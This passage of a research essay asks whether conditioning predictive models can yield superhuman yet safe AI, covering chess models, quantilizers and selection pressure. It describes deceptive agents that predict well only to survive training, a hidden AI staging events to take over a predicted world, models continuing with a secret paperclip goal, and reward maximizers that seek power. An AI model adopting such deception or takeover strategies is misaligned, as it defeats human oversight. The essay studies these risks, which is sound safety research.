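# Can Conditioning Alone Produce Superhuman AI, and Does Its Safety Survive?

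## Conditioning, maximizing and the dilemma between safety and strength

Conditioning a generative model means sampling from its outputs given that they meet some condition, such as following a prompt, carrying a high score or passing a test. Some AI safety proposals take a model that has learned to predict what people write and do, condition it on the output being unusually good, and use the result. The usual alternative, reinforcement learning, trains a system to maximize a score, and safety researchers worry about the strange and harmful strategies that such training can find. A conditioned model may avoid these strategies by staying close to human behavior, but this may also make it too weak to compete. Conditioning it on still better outputs may bring the strange strategies back.

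### The base distribution

A language model is trained to predict the next item in a sequence. It assigns a probability to every possible next item, and training raises the probability of the one that came next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each item in turn. The model's base distribution is the probabilities of all possible texts before anyone conditions the model or trains it on a score. A model with only this training is a base model, and the people or programs whose behavior the training data records are its demonstrators.

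Chess is a convenient example because hundreds of millions of games are online and a rating measures each player's skill, from roughly 500 for beginners to 3000 for the top professionals. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models only to predict game records, one character at a time. The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a leading chess engine. In a random sample of 100 of its games, every one had departed from the training data by the tenth turn. So a base distribution covers games that people might have played as well as recorded ones, all weighted by how likely they are.

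Suppose someone wants a game that White wins. Conditioning discards every other game and divides the probability of each remaining game by *p*, the share of the model's games that White wins. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the result the filtered model and works through an example with five outputs. Their base probabilities are 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three pass the test. Filtering raises those three to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. It preserves the ratios between them, so the second output is still 2.2 times as likely as the first. Dymetman proves that, of all distributions that produce only passing outputs, the filtered model is the closest to the base model in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

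### Four ways to condition

The most familiar way to condition a model is with a prompt. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) attaches a text encoder to a chess network and trains the combination on human games, so a user can ask in plain language for a particular opening or playing strength.

A score token does the same job with a number. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) put both players' ratings at the start of every game used to train their model, Allie. They represented each rating as a blend of two learned signals, "weak" for 500 and "strong" for 3000, so a rating of 2500 is one fifth weak and four fifths strong. During play, the user enters the rating they want, and the model predicts the moves of a player with that rating.

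The third method, rejection sampling, needs no label in the data. One samples a game, checks whether White won, and discards it if not. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes this as the simplest way to draw from a corrected version of a language model. It yields the filtered distribution exactly, but takes 1/*p* attempts per success on average. Prompts and score tokens take less compute, but they work only as well as the model has learned the link between the label and the behavior.

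Finally, one can fine-tune the model to imitate the filter by generating many games, keeping the wins, and training further on those until the model produces wins at the first attempt. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) uses "conditioning" for all of these methods. The term there covers any mechanism that yields a conditional of the distribution learned in pre-training, and the paper includes some kinds of reinforcement learning among the candidates.

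### What a maximizer does differently

Reinforcement learning tries outputs, scores them, and changes the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Korbak and colleagues point out that if nothing restrains this process, the best possible model under the objective puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or on the few that tie for first place. Such a model is a maximizer, a system that picks whatever scores highest, however unlike human behavior it is. Dymetman adds that with a pass-or-fail score, the filtered model and a model that repeats one winning game forever both score perfectly, so the objective doesn't favor either one.

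A common remedy makes the two approaches harder to tell apart. Developers subtract from the score a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the base model. The ideal result multiplies each output's base probability by exp(score/β) and rescales, which Korbak and colleagues interpret as a Bayesian update of the base model on the evidence of the score. If half of the base model's games are wins, and a win scores one point and a loss zero, then β = 1 raises the share of wins to 73% and β = 0.2 raises it to 99.3%, while the winning games keep their relative frequencies. As β shrinks toward zero, the ideal result approaches the filtered model, but actual networks may not. Dymetman argues that a network unable to represent the filtered distribution exactly will tend, as β falls, to concentrate on a handful of winning outputs. Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible but uncertain that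 fine-tuning on human feedback produces a conditioned predictor rather than an agent pursuing reward.

A single chess position shows the difference in behavior. Conditioning on a win multiplies the probability of each move by the chance of winning after that move, and divides by the chance of winning overall. Take three moves with invented numbers:

| Move | How often people play it | Chance of winning after it | Probability given a win | Maximizer's choice |
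|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 60% | 50% | 57.7% | never |
| Slightly better | 39.9% | 55% | 42.2% | never |
| Bizarre but strong | 0.1% | 90% | 0.17% | always |

The conditioned model shifts a little toward the better moves but still almost never plays the bizarre one. Conditioning on an outcome of probability *p* can raise the probability of anything by a factor of at most 1/*p*. Here *p* is about 0.52, so no move can become even twice as likely. The unlikely events that lead to a win can also happen anywhere in the game, so in many of the sampled wins White will have played ordinary moves and Black will have blundered.

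The same formula shows that the protection weakens as the requested outcome becomes rarer. This rarity, measured in bits, is the selection pressure, log2(1/*p*). A win in an even game is one bit, so conditioning on it can at most double the probability of any behavior. Twenty wins in a row is 20 bits, which raises the limit to a factor of about a million. The bizarre move could then become likely, depending on what else could explain the streak, such as weak opponents.

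Measurements on real chess systems support the contrast at low pressure. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested how well engines built to find the best move predict the move a human will play. Stockfish matched the human move 33% to 41% of the time, and Leela, an open-source engine that learns by playing itself, reached 46% at best. The paper's own model, Maia, adapts Leela's type of network but learns from human games, 12 million for each band of skill, and its versions peaked between 51% and 53%. According to the paper, 12 million games of self-play are enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman strength. The two systems differed mainly in what they learned to predict. When the researchers let Maia look ahead through possible continuations, as engines do, its match with human play fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

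*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) has since repeated the comparison with a newer architecture. The architecture predicts 57.1% of human moves when trained on human games. When built into Leela, it added more than 100 rating points and helped the engine beat Stockfish in tournaments. A maximizer's play can still overlap with human play. Leela's strongest version matched human moves far more often than its weakest did, because strong players and engines often find the same good move. But nothing in a maximizer's objective keeps it to human moves when other moves would serve that objective better.

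That freedom is harmless in chess, where winning is all the player wants. Elsewhere the score is usually a proxy score, a measurable stand-in that can diverge from the real aim. Hubinger and colleagues describe a system that always picks the action predicted to lead to the most happy people, as judged by cameras. It could well choose an action after which people only look happy on camera.

### What "superhuman" can mean

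Claims that a conditioned model can or cannot beat people often depend on which people are meant. The lowest standard is the average demonstrator. On Lichess, the site that supplied Maia's data, the mean rating was 1525 in 2020, and a system can exceed that while losing to every serious club player. The next standard is the best demonstrator, and "superhuman" without further qualification means better than that. This standard depends on the training data. A model trained only on games by players rated 1100 to 1900 would be superhuman in this sense if it played at 2200, but it would still lose to any grandmaster.

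A third standard, which Hubinger and colleagues call "max human", depends on what people could do rather than on what is in the data. It is the most that any conceivable group of highly capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. For chess, the group might be a panel of grandmasters with weeks to spend on each move. Chess engines probably already exceed max human. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) notes that, given enough search, one can treat a modern engine's evaluations as an oracle.

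### Two kinds of competitiveness

A safe design does little good if nobody uses it. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of competitiveness. Implementation competitiveness is how hard the design is to build compared with its alternatives, for example in computing power or data. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system, if it works as intended, is as capable as the alternatives. AI Impacts' earlier *Three kinds of competitiveness* separates performance, cost and date, and implementation competitiveness roughly covers the last two.

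A design can be easy to build and still fall short of superhuman strength. The largest of Monroe and colleagues' human-move predictors has 79 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model, so it is easy to build. But it plays as people play, and engines beat people. Building can also be hard. Zhang and colleagues found that doubling Allie's size did little for its predictions because the supply of human games was the bottleneck, whereas an engine that learns from self-play makes its own data. And if only one sample in a million passes a filter, each success takes about a million samples.

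Allie shows that conditioning on a high rating can produce weaker play than requested. Zhang and colleagues set the rating token to 2500, had the model play its most probable move each time, and tested it online against human players. Against opponents rated 2500, it performed at about 2260. They then added a modest search, averaging 50 simulated continuations per move and guided by win estimates that the model had also learned from human games. That version performed at 2528 and matched human moves as often as before, so a little optimization closed the gap without making the play visibly less human. However, the training data included players of that strength, so the experiment doesn't show what it would take to surpass them.

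### The dilemma

The difficulty can be put as five premises.

1. Conditioning is safer than maximizing only as far as it keeps outputs close to what people do.
2. Mild conditioning, on outcomes that people often reach, gives performance no better than that of the best demonstrators.
3. A design that does no better than the best demonstrators cannot compete with systems trained by reinforcement learning.
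4. Harder conditioning, on outcomes that are rare under the base distribution, can carry a model well past the best demonstrators.
5. Conditioning that hard selects the outputs that a maximizer would choose, including those that exploit a proxy score.

If all five hold, a conditioned design is either too weak to compete or about as dangerous as the maximizer it was meant to replace.

There are three competing positions on these premises. Hubinger and colleagues propose having a model predict the best work that people could do, and they reject premise 5 for everything up to max human. They argue that a careful request can ask for better work than the best demonstrators produced and still describe people doing it, and that this range may be enough to matter. They too expect conditioning to become unsafe above max human.

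People who regard asking for more as optimization already accept all five premises and rely mostly on premise 5. Their standard model is the quantilizer, an agent that samples from the top fraction of a base distribution and becomes a maximizer as that fraction shrinks.

People who think only reinforcement learning goes far beyond human ability accept premises 2 and 3 but deny premise 4. If the base distribution gives a skill practically no probability, no request, however extreme, will elicit it. Denying premise 4 does not help the case for conditioning, because conditioning would then be too weak however much pressure is applied.

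## The case for asking a model to predict the best humans

Hubinger and colleagues want to get useful work from a model with no aims of its own. Their main example is research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. They would condition a predictive model so that the most likely continuation is the work of an excellent human research team, and then read the prediction.

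### Years of research from a predictor

What people write depends on what has happened to them, so a model that predicts their writing well needs some estimate of events that the text leaves out. Hubinger and colleagues therefore treat a capable language model as a predictor of the world its training text comes from, as well as of the text. A user could condition the model on a researcher starting a project and ask for the write-up from a year later. To predict it accurately, the model has to estimate what the researcher would have tried and found during that year. The user then gets a year of research in the time it takes to generate a document, if the model can work out the results. Otherwise, the write-up will only look like research.

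The predictor in this proposal chooses each output only for its accuracy, whereas an agent chooses actions for their consequences. The predictor would not seize computers in order to predict better, because it chooses outputs regardless of whether they make later predictions easier. It can still describe long-term plans because it predicts people, who make such plans. Proponents hope that the plans it predicts careful, well-meaning researchers would write will be as safe as the researchers themselves.

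Training on text may not yield such a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues worry most that it will instead produce a deceptive agent, a system that has some other goal and predicts well only to get through training. They think training for prediction is less likely to do this than training for other goals, because prediction is so simple. Once a system has a good model of the world, specifying "predict the next word" takes little extra information, while specifying "satisfy human preferences" takes a great deal. An unrelated goal therefore has less of an advantage in simplicity over prediction. Evan Hubinger has since estimated a roughly 5 to 10% chance that pre-training, perhaps with light further training, produces a deceptive agent.

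The proposal also goes beyond training a system to copy particular people, which would not push it to exceed them. A user can ask a predictor about people who never existed or circumstances that never arose. The mildest case in the paper is a single real researcher who is always well rested and in a good mood. Researchers' best and worst days differ a lot, so a long run of best days would be valuable. Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022), a forerunner of the paper, describes a far more ambitious scenario, in which humanity bans research into more capable machine learning in the year 2000 and starts spending 2% of GDP on alignment. In 4000 its researchers finish a textbook that solves alignment, and the user asks the model for the textbook's contents.

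Hubinger and colleagues ran a much smaller test on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model generated text saying there was no single solution. When they relabeled the document as a technical report from ARC, the Alignment Research Center, the generated text said that the report presented a full solution. Naming a more credible author apparently made a real attempt more likely, but the model produced only an introduction full of promises. This points to a general limit on prompts, which can specify a text that claims to solve the problem, or one that reviewers praise, but not one that solves it.

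Another difficulty with asking for work from the future is that the model may treat the future date as fake. A related version of GPT-3.5 often classified newspaper excerpts as fake when they carried dates after 2022, but classified the same excerpts as real when they carried earlier dates. Given a future date, a model like that will predict what someone today would write under it, which won't include work that nobody today could do. Hubinger and colleagues suggest marking all training text with its true date and web address, so that the model can treat a future date as real.

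### How much to ask for

Hubinger and colleagues hope to safely get abilities up to the max-human level, which no real team has reached because none has had ideal conditions. They are betting that the first models powerful enough to transform the world will fall below that level. Careful conditioning could then extract everything those models can do, and people could use the results to work out how to align the stronger models that follow.

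Within this range, they advise asking for exactly as much as the model can deliver, a limit they call the capability elicitation frontier, which moves outward as models improve. Asking for less wastes ability, while asking for more doesn't improve the work and raises the chance that the predicted author is an AI. By this standard, "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" is a bad prompt for any model that could not write one.

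The paper suggests finding the frontier by listing requests from likely to unlikely, measuring how the results improve down the list, and stopping when they no longer do. Return-conditioned agents, which learn to predict actions from the score that followed, would give finer control because the user can name an exact score, much as a quantilizer's user chooses the top fraction of outputs to sample from. But the user could also easily name a score far beyond any in the data.

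This search for the frontier is less safe than it sounds, because we can only see that the results have stopped improving after going at least one step too far. Someone also has to judge the results, which is easy in chess but hard in alignment research, where a persuasive mistake can look like progress.

### Whether predicted people can compete with agents

The proposal rules out asking a model to predict AI systems and training agents to pursue goals, both of which other developers are free to do. Hubinger and colleagues accept that this makes it uncompetitive above the level of the best humans, but they argue that the loss should be small below that level. They assume that pre-training supplies most of a language model's abilities and that later training mainly directs them, in which case a good enough condition should elicit nearly anything the model can do.

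An agent's most obvious advantage is that it can form long-term plans and strategies. But people do this too, so a model that predicts people can produce plans like theirs.

An agent can also learn to use its limited computation on whatever matters most for the task, whereas a predictor may use some of it on trivia, because its training rewards guessing the exact synonym and punctuation mark as well as the substance. Hubinger and colleagues reply that every good predictor has to model some things in more detail than others, since none can model the whole world equally well. They expect the waste to shrink as models master the easy details. A prompt that fixes the format and tone also removes some of it.

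This reply weakens the safety case a little. A predictor that manages its own computation well does some optimization internally. It might search for an algorithm to help with a hard prediction, and find and run one that pursues a goal of its own. An aligned agent would try to avoid this, according to the paper, but a pure predictor would have no reason to.

Step-by-step reasoning raises a greater difficulty. Language models solve harder problems when they write out the intermediate steps. According to the paper, this helps partly because careful steps make it more likely that the writer is a good reasoner, and partly because each step is easier to predict, so the model applies more computation in total. Both benefits remain if the predicted reasoner is human. But people divide problems into parts that suit people. Some of those parts may be hard for a model and others unnecessary, and it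 would do better with steps that fit its own abilities.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on a person who happens to share the model's strengths and weaknesses, but that description fits an AI better than a human. They also suggest conditioning on a person whose job is to break problems down for an AI, but this implies that the person's world contains AIs. They still consider the problem serious.

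This problem has probably become more serious since, because developers now train models' written reasoning directly for success at tasks. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls it unclear whether a model treats this reasoning as the thoughts of the character it is portraying or as a computation that merely helps to produce the character's answer. In the second case, no predicted person is doing the reasoning, so an argument that relies on borrowing human plans does not cover it.

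### When the likeliest author is an AI

How far the proposal can go depends on who would have written the requested text. Hubinger and colleagues compare asking for an exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 and in 2022. In 1990 the players would most likely have been exceptional people, but by 2022 a strong enough game had almost certainly come from an engine. Similarly, a model asked for research that no group of people could produce would predict the work of an AI, which may be malign.

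The paper reports a small sign of this in GPT-3.5. The model wrote a bland article about the future of AI and ended it by naming an AI writer as the author. When asked for the author's name at the start instead, the model gave "Sophia". The text may have shifted the model's prediction toward an AI author, though OpenAI's later training could also have biased the model toward describing itself as an AI.

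A model that predicts what a malign superintelligence would say can be dangerous even if the model is not superintelligent itself, just as a person doing their best to say what that AI would say would be a bad person to take advice from. The danger can arise even if the training data contains no such AI, as long as the model represents the possibility that one exists. Hubinger and colleagues mostly make the worst-case assumption that reading a single such output is fatal.

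*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (Lucassen et al., 2022) quantifies the argument. It considers an AI that has secretly taken control of the world the model is predicting. The AI expects people elsewhere to query predictors, anticipates what they will ask for, and arranges events to match so that its own text reaches them. If people would meet a request with probability *x*, and this AI would certainly meet it, conditioning on the request multiplies the odds that such an AI is in control by 1/*x*.

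Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model gives such an AI a probability of 0.001. If people would meet the request with probability 0.1, the chance that the AI is the predicted author is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1), or about 1%. Less likely requests change the picture quickly:

| Chance that people would meet the request | Chance that the AI is the predicted author |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% |
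| 0.01 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 91% |
| 0.00001 | 99% |

In the last row, the request has a total probability of about 0.00101, nearly all of it from the AI. Conditioning on the request can multiply any other probability by at most 990, just enough to raise the probability of an AI author from 0.001 to 0.99. So about ten bits of selection pressure change the model's prediction from an almost certainly human author to an almost certainly artificial one.

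The top row also contains the best argument for the proposal. If a research program has a one-in-ten chance of success, conditioning on its success discards the likely failures, and 99% of what remains is successful human work. Lucassen and colleagues conclude that when a hidden AI is improbable, predicting the outcome of an uncertain plan can work far better than carrying it out. The predicted researchers only have to write the answer down, so it doesn't matter if their world can't use it.

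The table also suggests that the ceiling may be well below max human, because the arithmetic depends on the probability the model assigns to people doing the work, not only on whether they could. An ideal team could do five years of flawless work, but if the model gives that a one-in-a-million chance, a hidden AI is the better explanation. The chess example supports the same conclusion without a hidden AI. As machines produce more of the best work in a field, an excellent result becomes weaker evidence of a human author, even when people could have achieved it.

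The figure of 0.001 is invented. Hubinger and colleagues think the real figure could be quite high by the time anyone has such a powerful predictor, because even uncertainty about what other laboratories have built would raise it. But assuming that the AI always meets the request may be too pessimistic. A commenter on the post by Lucassen and colleagues pointed out that if the AI has to guess what users will ask for, and guesses right one time in ten, its odds rise by only a tenth as much. Users might then protect themselves by choosing their requests at random.

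The reply was that choosing at random is no better than making a vaguer request. Take four mutually exclusive events, each with a probability of one in eight. If a user picks one at random to condition on, an AI that guesses among them is right a quarter of the time, so its odds double. Asking for "one of these four events", which has a probability of one half, also doubles them. The practical advice from this exchange is to ask for the least specific thing that would be useful.

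### What each remedy costs

Hubinger and colleagues describe several ways to make a human author more likely. One is to train the model only on data from before powerful AI was plausible. If this cut the probability of a hidden AI from one in a thousand to one in a million, the request in the last row of the table would carry a risk of about 9% instead of 99%. The model would lose all recent data, though, and the user could ask only about the years up to the present. Training on all the data and asking about an altered past avoids that loss, but a model with data up to 2022 has ample evidence that there was no nuclear war in 2020, so a prompt that describes one may lead it to predict fiction or a deception.

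Another remedy is to describe a world in which nobody can build powerful AI. The paper's suggestions include a disaster that destroys chip factories, a long slump in AI research, and a nuclear war that some alignment researchers survive. The event can be terrible because the user only wants the text. But this remedy doesn't rule out an AI that already exists, which could fake the reports of the disaster too. Adding a disaster also makes the described situation less likely. If a disaster has probability 0.01 and a breakthrough after it has probability 0.1, together they have probability 0.001. That equals the invented figure for a hidden AI, so the AI is as likely to be the author as the researchers are. Jermyn's two thousand years of restraint would lower the probability far more. A commenter on that post suggested that the most likely explanation for such a strange history might be that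 an AI had taken over and was staging it.

Short predictions leave less time for somebody in the predicted world to build a dangerous AI, and a user could run many of them in parallel on separate parts of a problem. But some research has to happen in sequence, and feeding one run's results into the next does not solve this. A year's worth of research is much less likely to appear overnight than over a year, so each added run makes a hidden AI a more likely explanation for the results. *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*, a follow-up to Jermyn's post, encounters the same problem and leaves open how to insert future research into the past without making a malicious AI the most likely explanation.

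Risk can also accumulate across parallel runs. If each run has an independent 1% chance of predicting a malign AI, a hundred runs have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. The risk grows more slowly if the runs' outcomes are correlated, as they would be if the model were nearly certain whether such AIs exist and only its users were unsure.

The paper also considers removing AI-written text from the training data, so that the model learns never to predict an AI author. Any AI-written text left in the data would make this less effective, and a malign AI could still get people to write what it wants. Another option is to accept AI authors and condition on a world that builds them safely, but this requires knowing which methods are safe. Accepting only proofs that a computer can check would limit the harm an output could do, but it would rule out nearly everything else people want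 from a powerful model.

The remaining option is to ask for less, which directly trades capability for safety. The other remedies can at best move the safe limit from the median person toward max human. None of them addresses the related danger that the model might give some probability to its data coming from a simulation whose operators can make anything happen. This possibility sets a second limit on how improbable a request can safely be, and moving the request into the past doesn't relax that limit. Hubinger and colleagues think the solution has to come from changes to training or from tools for inspecting the model's internal workings.

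### Whom current models predict

The argument depends on models estimating what kind of author wrote a text and continuing it accordingly, and there is now good evidence that they do. Marks and colleagues, who credit the 2023 paper among others for their ideas, describe an AI assistant as a character that a language model has learned to portray. They draw on several experiments by other groups. In the best known, researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into code, and in unrelated conversations it began to express a wish to harm people. Training on the same code did not cause this broader change when the prompts explicitly asked for the flaws. Flaws that nobody asked for suggest a malicious author, but a request explains them without malice.

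The characters draw on both people and machines. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. In a different test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's answer, a remark about hiding a secret goal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips, the stock example of a dangerous AI's goal. Marks and colleagues find it very implausible that Claude's later training encouraged that particular goal, and conclude that it probably came from writing about AI.

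*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026) tested the influence of such writing by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models on different data. The first was trained on ordinary data, and the second on data from which a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI. The third was trained on ordinary data plus synthetic documents about AIs that misbehave, and the fourth on the filtered data plus documents about AIs that behave well. The added documents made up about 1% or less of a later training stage. All four models then went through the same assistant training and answered questions that offered a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action.

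Without further instructions, the model trained on text about misbehaving AIs chose the misaligned action 60% of the time, compared with 46% for the model trained on ordinary data and 35% for the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs. After more training on harmless multiple-choice and coding questions, the first two models returned to roughly the rates they had shown before they became assistants, while the third improved. So the text a model learns from has a lasting effect on what kind of AI it predicts.

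The size of the effect is less certain. The synthetic documents described situations similar to those in many of the test questions, and one commenter suspected that this similarity explained much of the result. Tice and colleagues partly guarded against this by generating the documents without using 1,503 of the 4,174 questions, which were drawn from a separate textbook.

The filter in this study removed discussion of AI rather than text written by AIs, so it is similar to, but not the same as, the remedy in the 2023 paper. It has a similar drawback, though. Tice and colleagues do not expect to recommend filtering, because a model that had read little about AI risk would give poor advice about it and be a poor assistant for alignment research. Adding good examples also worked better than filtering alone.

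Both studies assume that the model will be predicting an AI. Hubinger and colleagues called it highly unsafe to ask a predictive model for an AI's output, but developers now teach their assistants from early in training that the character they portray is an AI. Marks and colleagues respond by asking for better AI characters in the training data. In effect, this uses the data instead of the prompt to make aligned AIs more likely. It could raise the max-human ceiling, since the predicted author would no longer have to be a person. But it also gives up the original reason for trusting the output, which was that people had produced, or could have produced, similar things.

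No experiment here tests the central claim, that asking for better work than people could do shifts the prediction toward a malign AI. Hubinger and colleagues listed a version of this test among their open problems. Researchers would prompt a model with the statement that a very advanced technology, such as molecular nanotechnology, now exists, and measure whether the model attributes it to people or to AIs. The studies of character make some kind of shift plausible, but they don't show how improbable a request has to be to cause it, or how often the predicted AI would be malign.

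### Hudson's case for predictors

Rubi Hudson, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, made a separate case for predictive models about a year later, when most of the other co-authors had moved on to other work. Hudson thinks that one way of using predictors involves improbable hypothetical worlds, but that predictors are worth having without them.

Part of the case for using superhuman predictors is that they will exist anyway. Any agent that chooses actions for their consequences must be able to predict those consequences, so it contains a predictive model that developers might extract. Developers can also turn a predictor into an agent by adding only software that proposes actions and evaluates outcomes. Hudson therefore expects superhuman predictors and superhuman agents to arrive together. This would remove much of the worry that predictors will perform less well than agents, and developers would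 be left to choose how to use what they have built.

Hudson also puts more weight on how training could prevent deception. A short formula can express the goal of accurate prediction, so a model may learn that goal fully before it can recognize that it is in training. If every prediction is a separate episode, the model also gains nothing from doing worse on one prediction to do better on another. Hudson would start with a goal that discourages deception and ask what people can do with it, whereas most researchers who study deceptive agents start with a desirable goal and ask how to avoid deception while training for it.

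One answer is to divide an agent's work between a person and a model. The person proposes a plan, such as a policy for a laboratory or a government, the model predicts what would happen, and the person decides whether that is good. To be useful, the model only has to predict better than people do. It does not have to produce research beyond human ability, so the user doesn't need to ask for a text that only an AI could have written. A plan that somebody is seriously considering is also a fairly probable event, which keeps the request near the top of the table above. But people still have to think of the plans, and the combination may be slower and less inventive than an agent that searches for plans itself.

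Predicting the results of real plans brings back two problems that hypothetical worlds were meant to avoid. First, the model predicts what people will observe, which may differ from what is true, as with the people who only look happy on camera. Second, predictions change the events they describe. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a model forecasts a stock market fall, people sell in response, and their selling causes the fall. A powerful predictor with many self-confirming forecasts to choose from could push the world toward whatever is easiest to predict. Hudson has been working on a remedy in which the model makes a separate prediction for each way people might respond.

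Hudson thinks the largest risk is that nobody will use predictors in this way, because the laboratory with the best one could turn it into an agent instead. Critics of the conditioning approach add that careful use gets less out of each model, so developers would have to wait for a larger and more dangerous model to do work that a smaller one could already do with fewer restrictions. Hudson agrees that larger models are more dangerous but expects developers to build them regardless, and wants the problems of powerful predictors solved before they do.

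## The case that asking for more is already optimization

Hubinger and colleagues are wary of improbable requests because the most likely author of the answer may be an AI. A broader objection applies even if every predicted author is human. Asking for an outcome that people almost never reach is a way of searching for it. On this view, a hard enough search finds strange and harmful strategies, and it matters little whether developers search by filtering samples, giving the model a high target score or training on rewards.

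### How much conditioning can raise a risk

Let A be the requested outcome, which has probability *p* under the base distribution, and let B be something the user wants to avoid. The probability of B given A is the probability that both happen, divided by *p*. Both cannot happen more often than B does, so:

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / *p* ≤ P(B) / *p*

This is the 1/*p* limit that kept the bizarre chess move rare, and it also applies to costs. If every output has a hidden cost of zero or more, the outputs that pass a test contribute at most the whole of the original average cost. Conditioning on passing, which has probability *p*, divides that contribution by *p*, so the average cost of the passing outputs is at most 1/*p* times the average over all outputs.

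Jessica Taylor arrived at this limit in 2015 while looking for an agent that pursues a goal, but not too hard. Taylor's quantilizer samples from the top fraction *q* of actions, ranked by expected score. An action drawn from the base distribution has a 0.1 probability of landing in the top tenth, so a quantilizer is a base distribution conditioned on a good rank, with *q* in place of *p*. According to *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, picking from the top 10% does at most 10 times as much harm on average as following the base distribution, and picking from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much.

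Taylor also proved that a quantilizer gets the best score of any strategy with the same guarantee. If a designer may multiply the probability of any action by at most 10, the best strategy is to multiply the probability of the highest-scoring tenth by 10 and drop everything else. If the designer exceeds that limit for some action, all the hidden harm might come from that action.

MIRI's example is a system that has to reduce cancer rates. Spreading some other deadly disease would reduce them, but people almost never try that, so a quantilizer based on human actions rarely would either. Quantilizing also answers an old objection to agents that stop at "good enough", that they might build a maximizer to make sure of reaching their threshold. A quantilizer would seldom do so if building maximizers is very rare in its base distribution.

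Somebody still has to choose *q*. A value that is too large gives mediocre results, while one that is too small may leave only actions that exploit the score in the top fraction. If the score is bad enough, every high-ranking action is harmful and no value of *q* helps. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) defends limited selection. One advantage over the original quantilizer, suggested in a discussion of the paper, is that *q* comes from theory, so people might be less tempted to adjust it by hand. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

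Some critics consider quantilizers to be optimizers under another name. Suppose the base distribution favors simple strategies, so that one with an *n*-bit description has a probability of about 2^−*n*. A quantilizer that samples from the top 2^−*n* of this distribution will then do at least roughly as well as the best *n*-bit strategy. Conversely, an optimizer can specify a strategy in the top 2^−*n* by giving its position in a fixed pseudo-random list, which takes about *n* bits. So a quantilizer performs roughly as well as a perfect optimizer whose output is limited to about *n* bits. However, the first half of this argument wouldn't apply to a base distribution that accurately describes people, because people don't behave like random short programs.

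### Forty decisions in a row

The limit depends heavily on how many decisions have to go right. Suppose a task takes 40 independent decisions, and good humans make the needed choice with the same probability at each one. Suppose also that the base distribution gives a disaster a one-in-a-million probability.

| How often people make each needed choice | Chance of getting all 40 right | Selection pressure | Upper limit on the disaster |
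|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.67 | 0.6 bits | 1.5 in a million |
| 90% | 0.015 | 6 bits | 7 in 100,000 |
| 80% | 0.00013 | 13 bits | 0.8% |
| 70% | 0.0000006 | 21 bits | none |
| 50% | 0.0000000000009 | 40 bits | none |

At 90%, a user can ask for complete success and keep the chance of the disaster below 7 in 100,000. At 50%, the chance of success is about 10^−12, and the formula allows the disaster to become a trillion times as likely, so it sets no limit. The formula stops limiting the risk at about 71%, where success becomes as rare as the disaster.

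An agent that always picks from the better half of human choices does nothing unusual at any one step, but few people would produce its whole sequence of choices. Examining its decisions one at a time would therefore not reveal how unusual the sequence is. MIRI's announcement mentions that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to repeated decisions by assuming that their costs are independent. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of acting step by step. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm, so the resulting policy is not fundamentally harder to compute than an ordinary optimal one. A simple case shows how much such an assumption can help. If only a single bad decision could cause the disaster, and the decisions are independent, then asking for 40 even-odds successes at most doubles the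 risk at each step. The total risk rises from one in a million to at most two in a million, even though the request applies 40 bits of pressure. This bound would not cover harms that build up over many innocent-looking steps, such as gradually acquiring money and access.

### Whether disasters and high scores go together

A limit too loose to rule out a disaster does not show that one will happen. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on the requested outcome A multiplies the probability of a disaster B by exactly P(A given B) / P(A), which is how often the outcome occurs when there is a disaster, divided by how often it occurs overall.

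In the even-odds version of the 40 decisions, if the disaster doesn't affect the chance of success, its probability stays at one in a million however hard the user selects. If the disaster is a shortcut that always produces success, it becomes nearly certain, because the shortcut occurs about a million times as often as 40 good choices in a row. If it produces success only one time in a billion, its probability rises to about 0.1%. The argument against extreme requests therefore also depends on the premise that the harmful strategies in the base distribution are unusually good at getting high scores.

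*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) cites several earlier results that give general reasons to expect this. When resources are limited, pushing up a score that counts only some of what people care about can make the rest arbitrarily bad. In a formal model of power, the strategies that maximize reward tend to involve gaining power. And an agent can make long-term reward almost certain only by controlling whatever might interfere with it, including people. These results concern scores close to the maximum, so they are weaker evidence about requests for work somewhat better than the best researchers have done, which is the range that Hubinger and colleagues want to use.

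### Penalized reinforcement learning as conditioning

If selection pressure is what matters, conditioning and reinforcement learning ought to give similar results at similar pressure. With a KL penalty, the ideal results are identical, and the proof is short. Let P₀ be the base distribution, r(x) the score of output x, and β the weight of the penalty. The developer wants the distribution P with the highest value of

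average score − β × KL(P, P₀).

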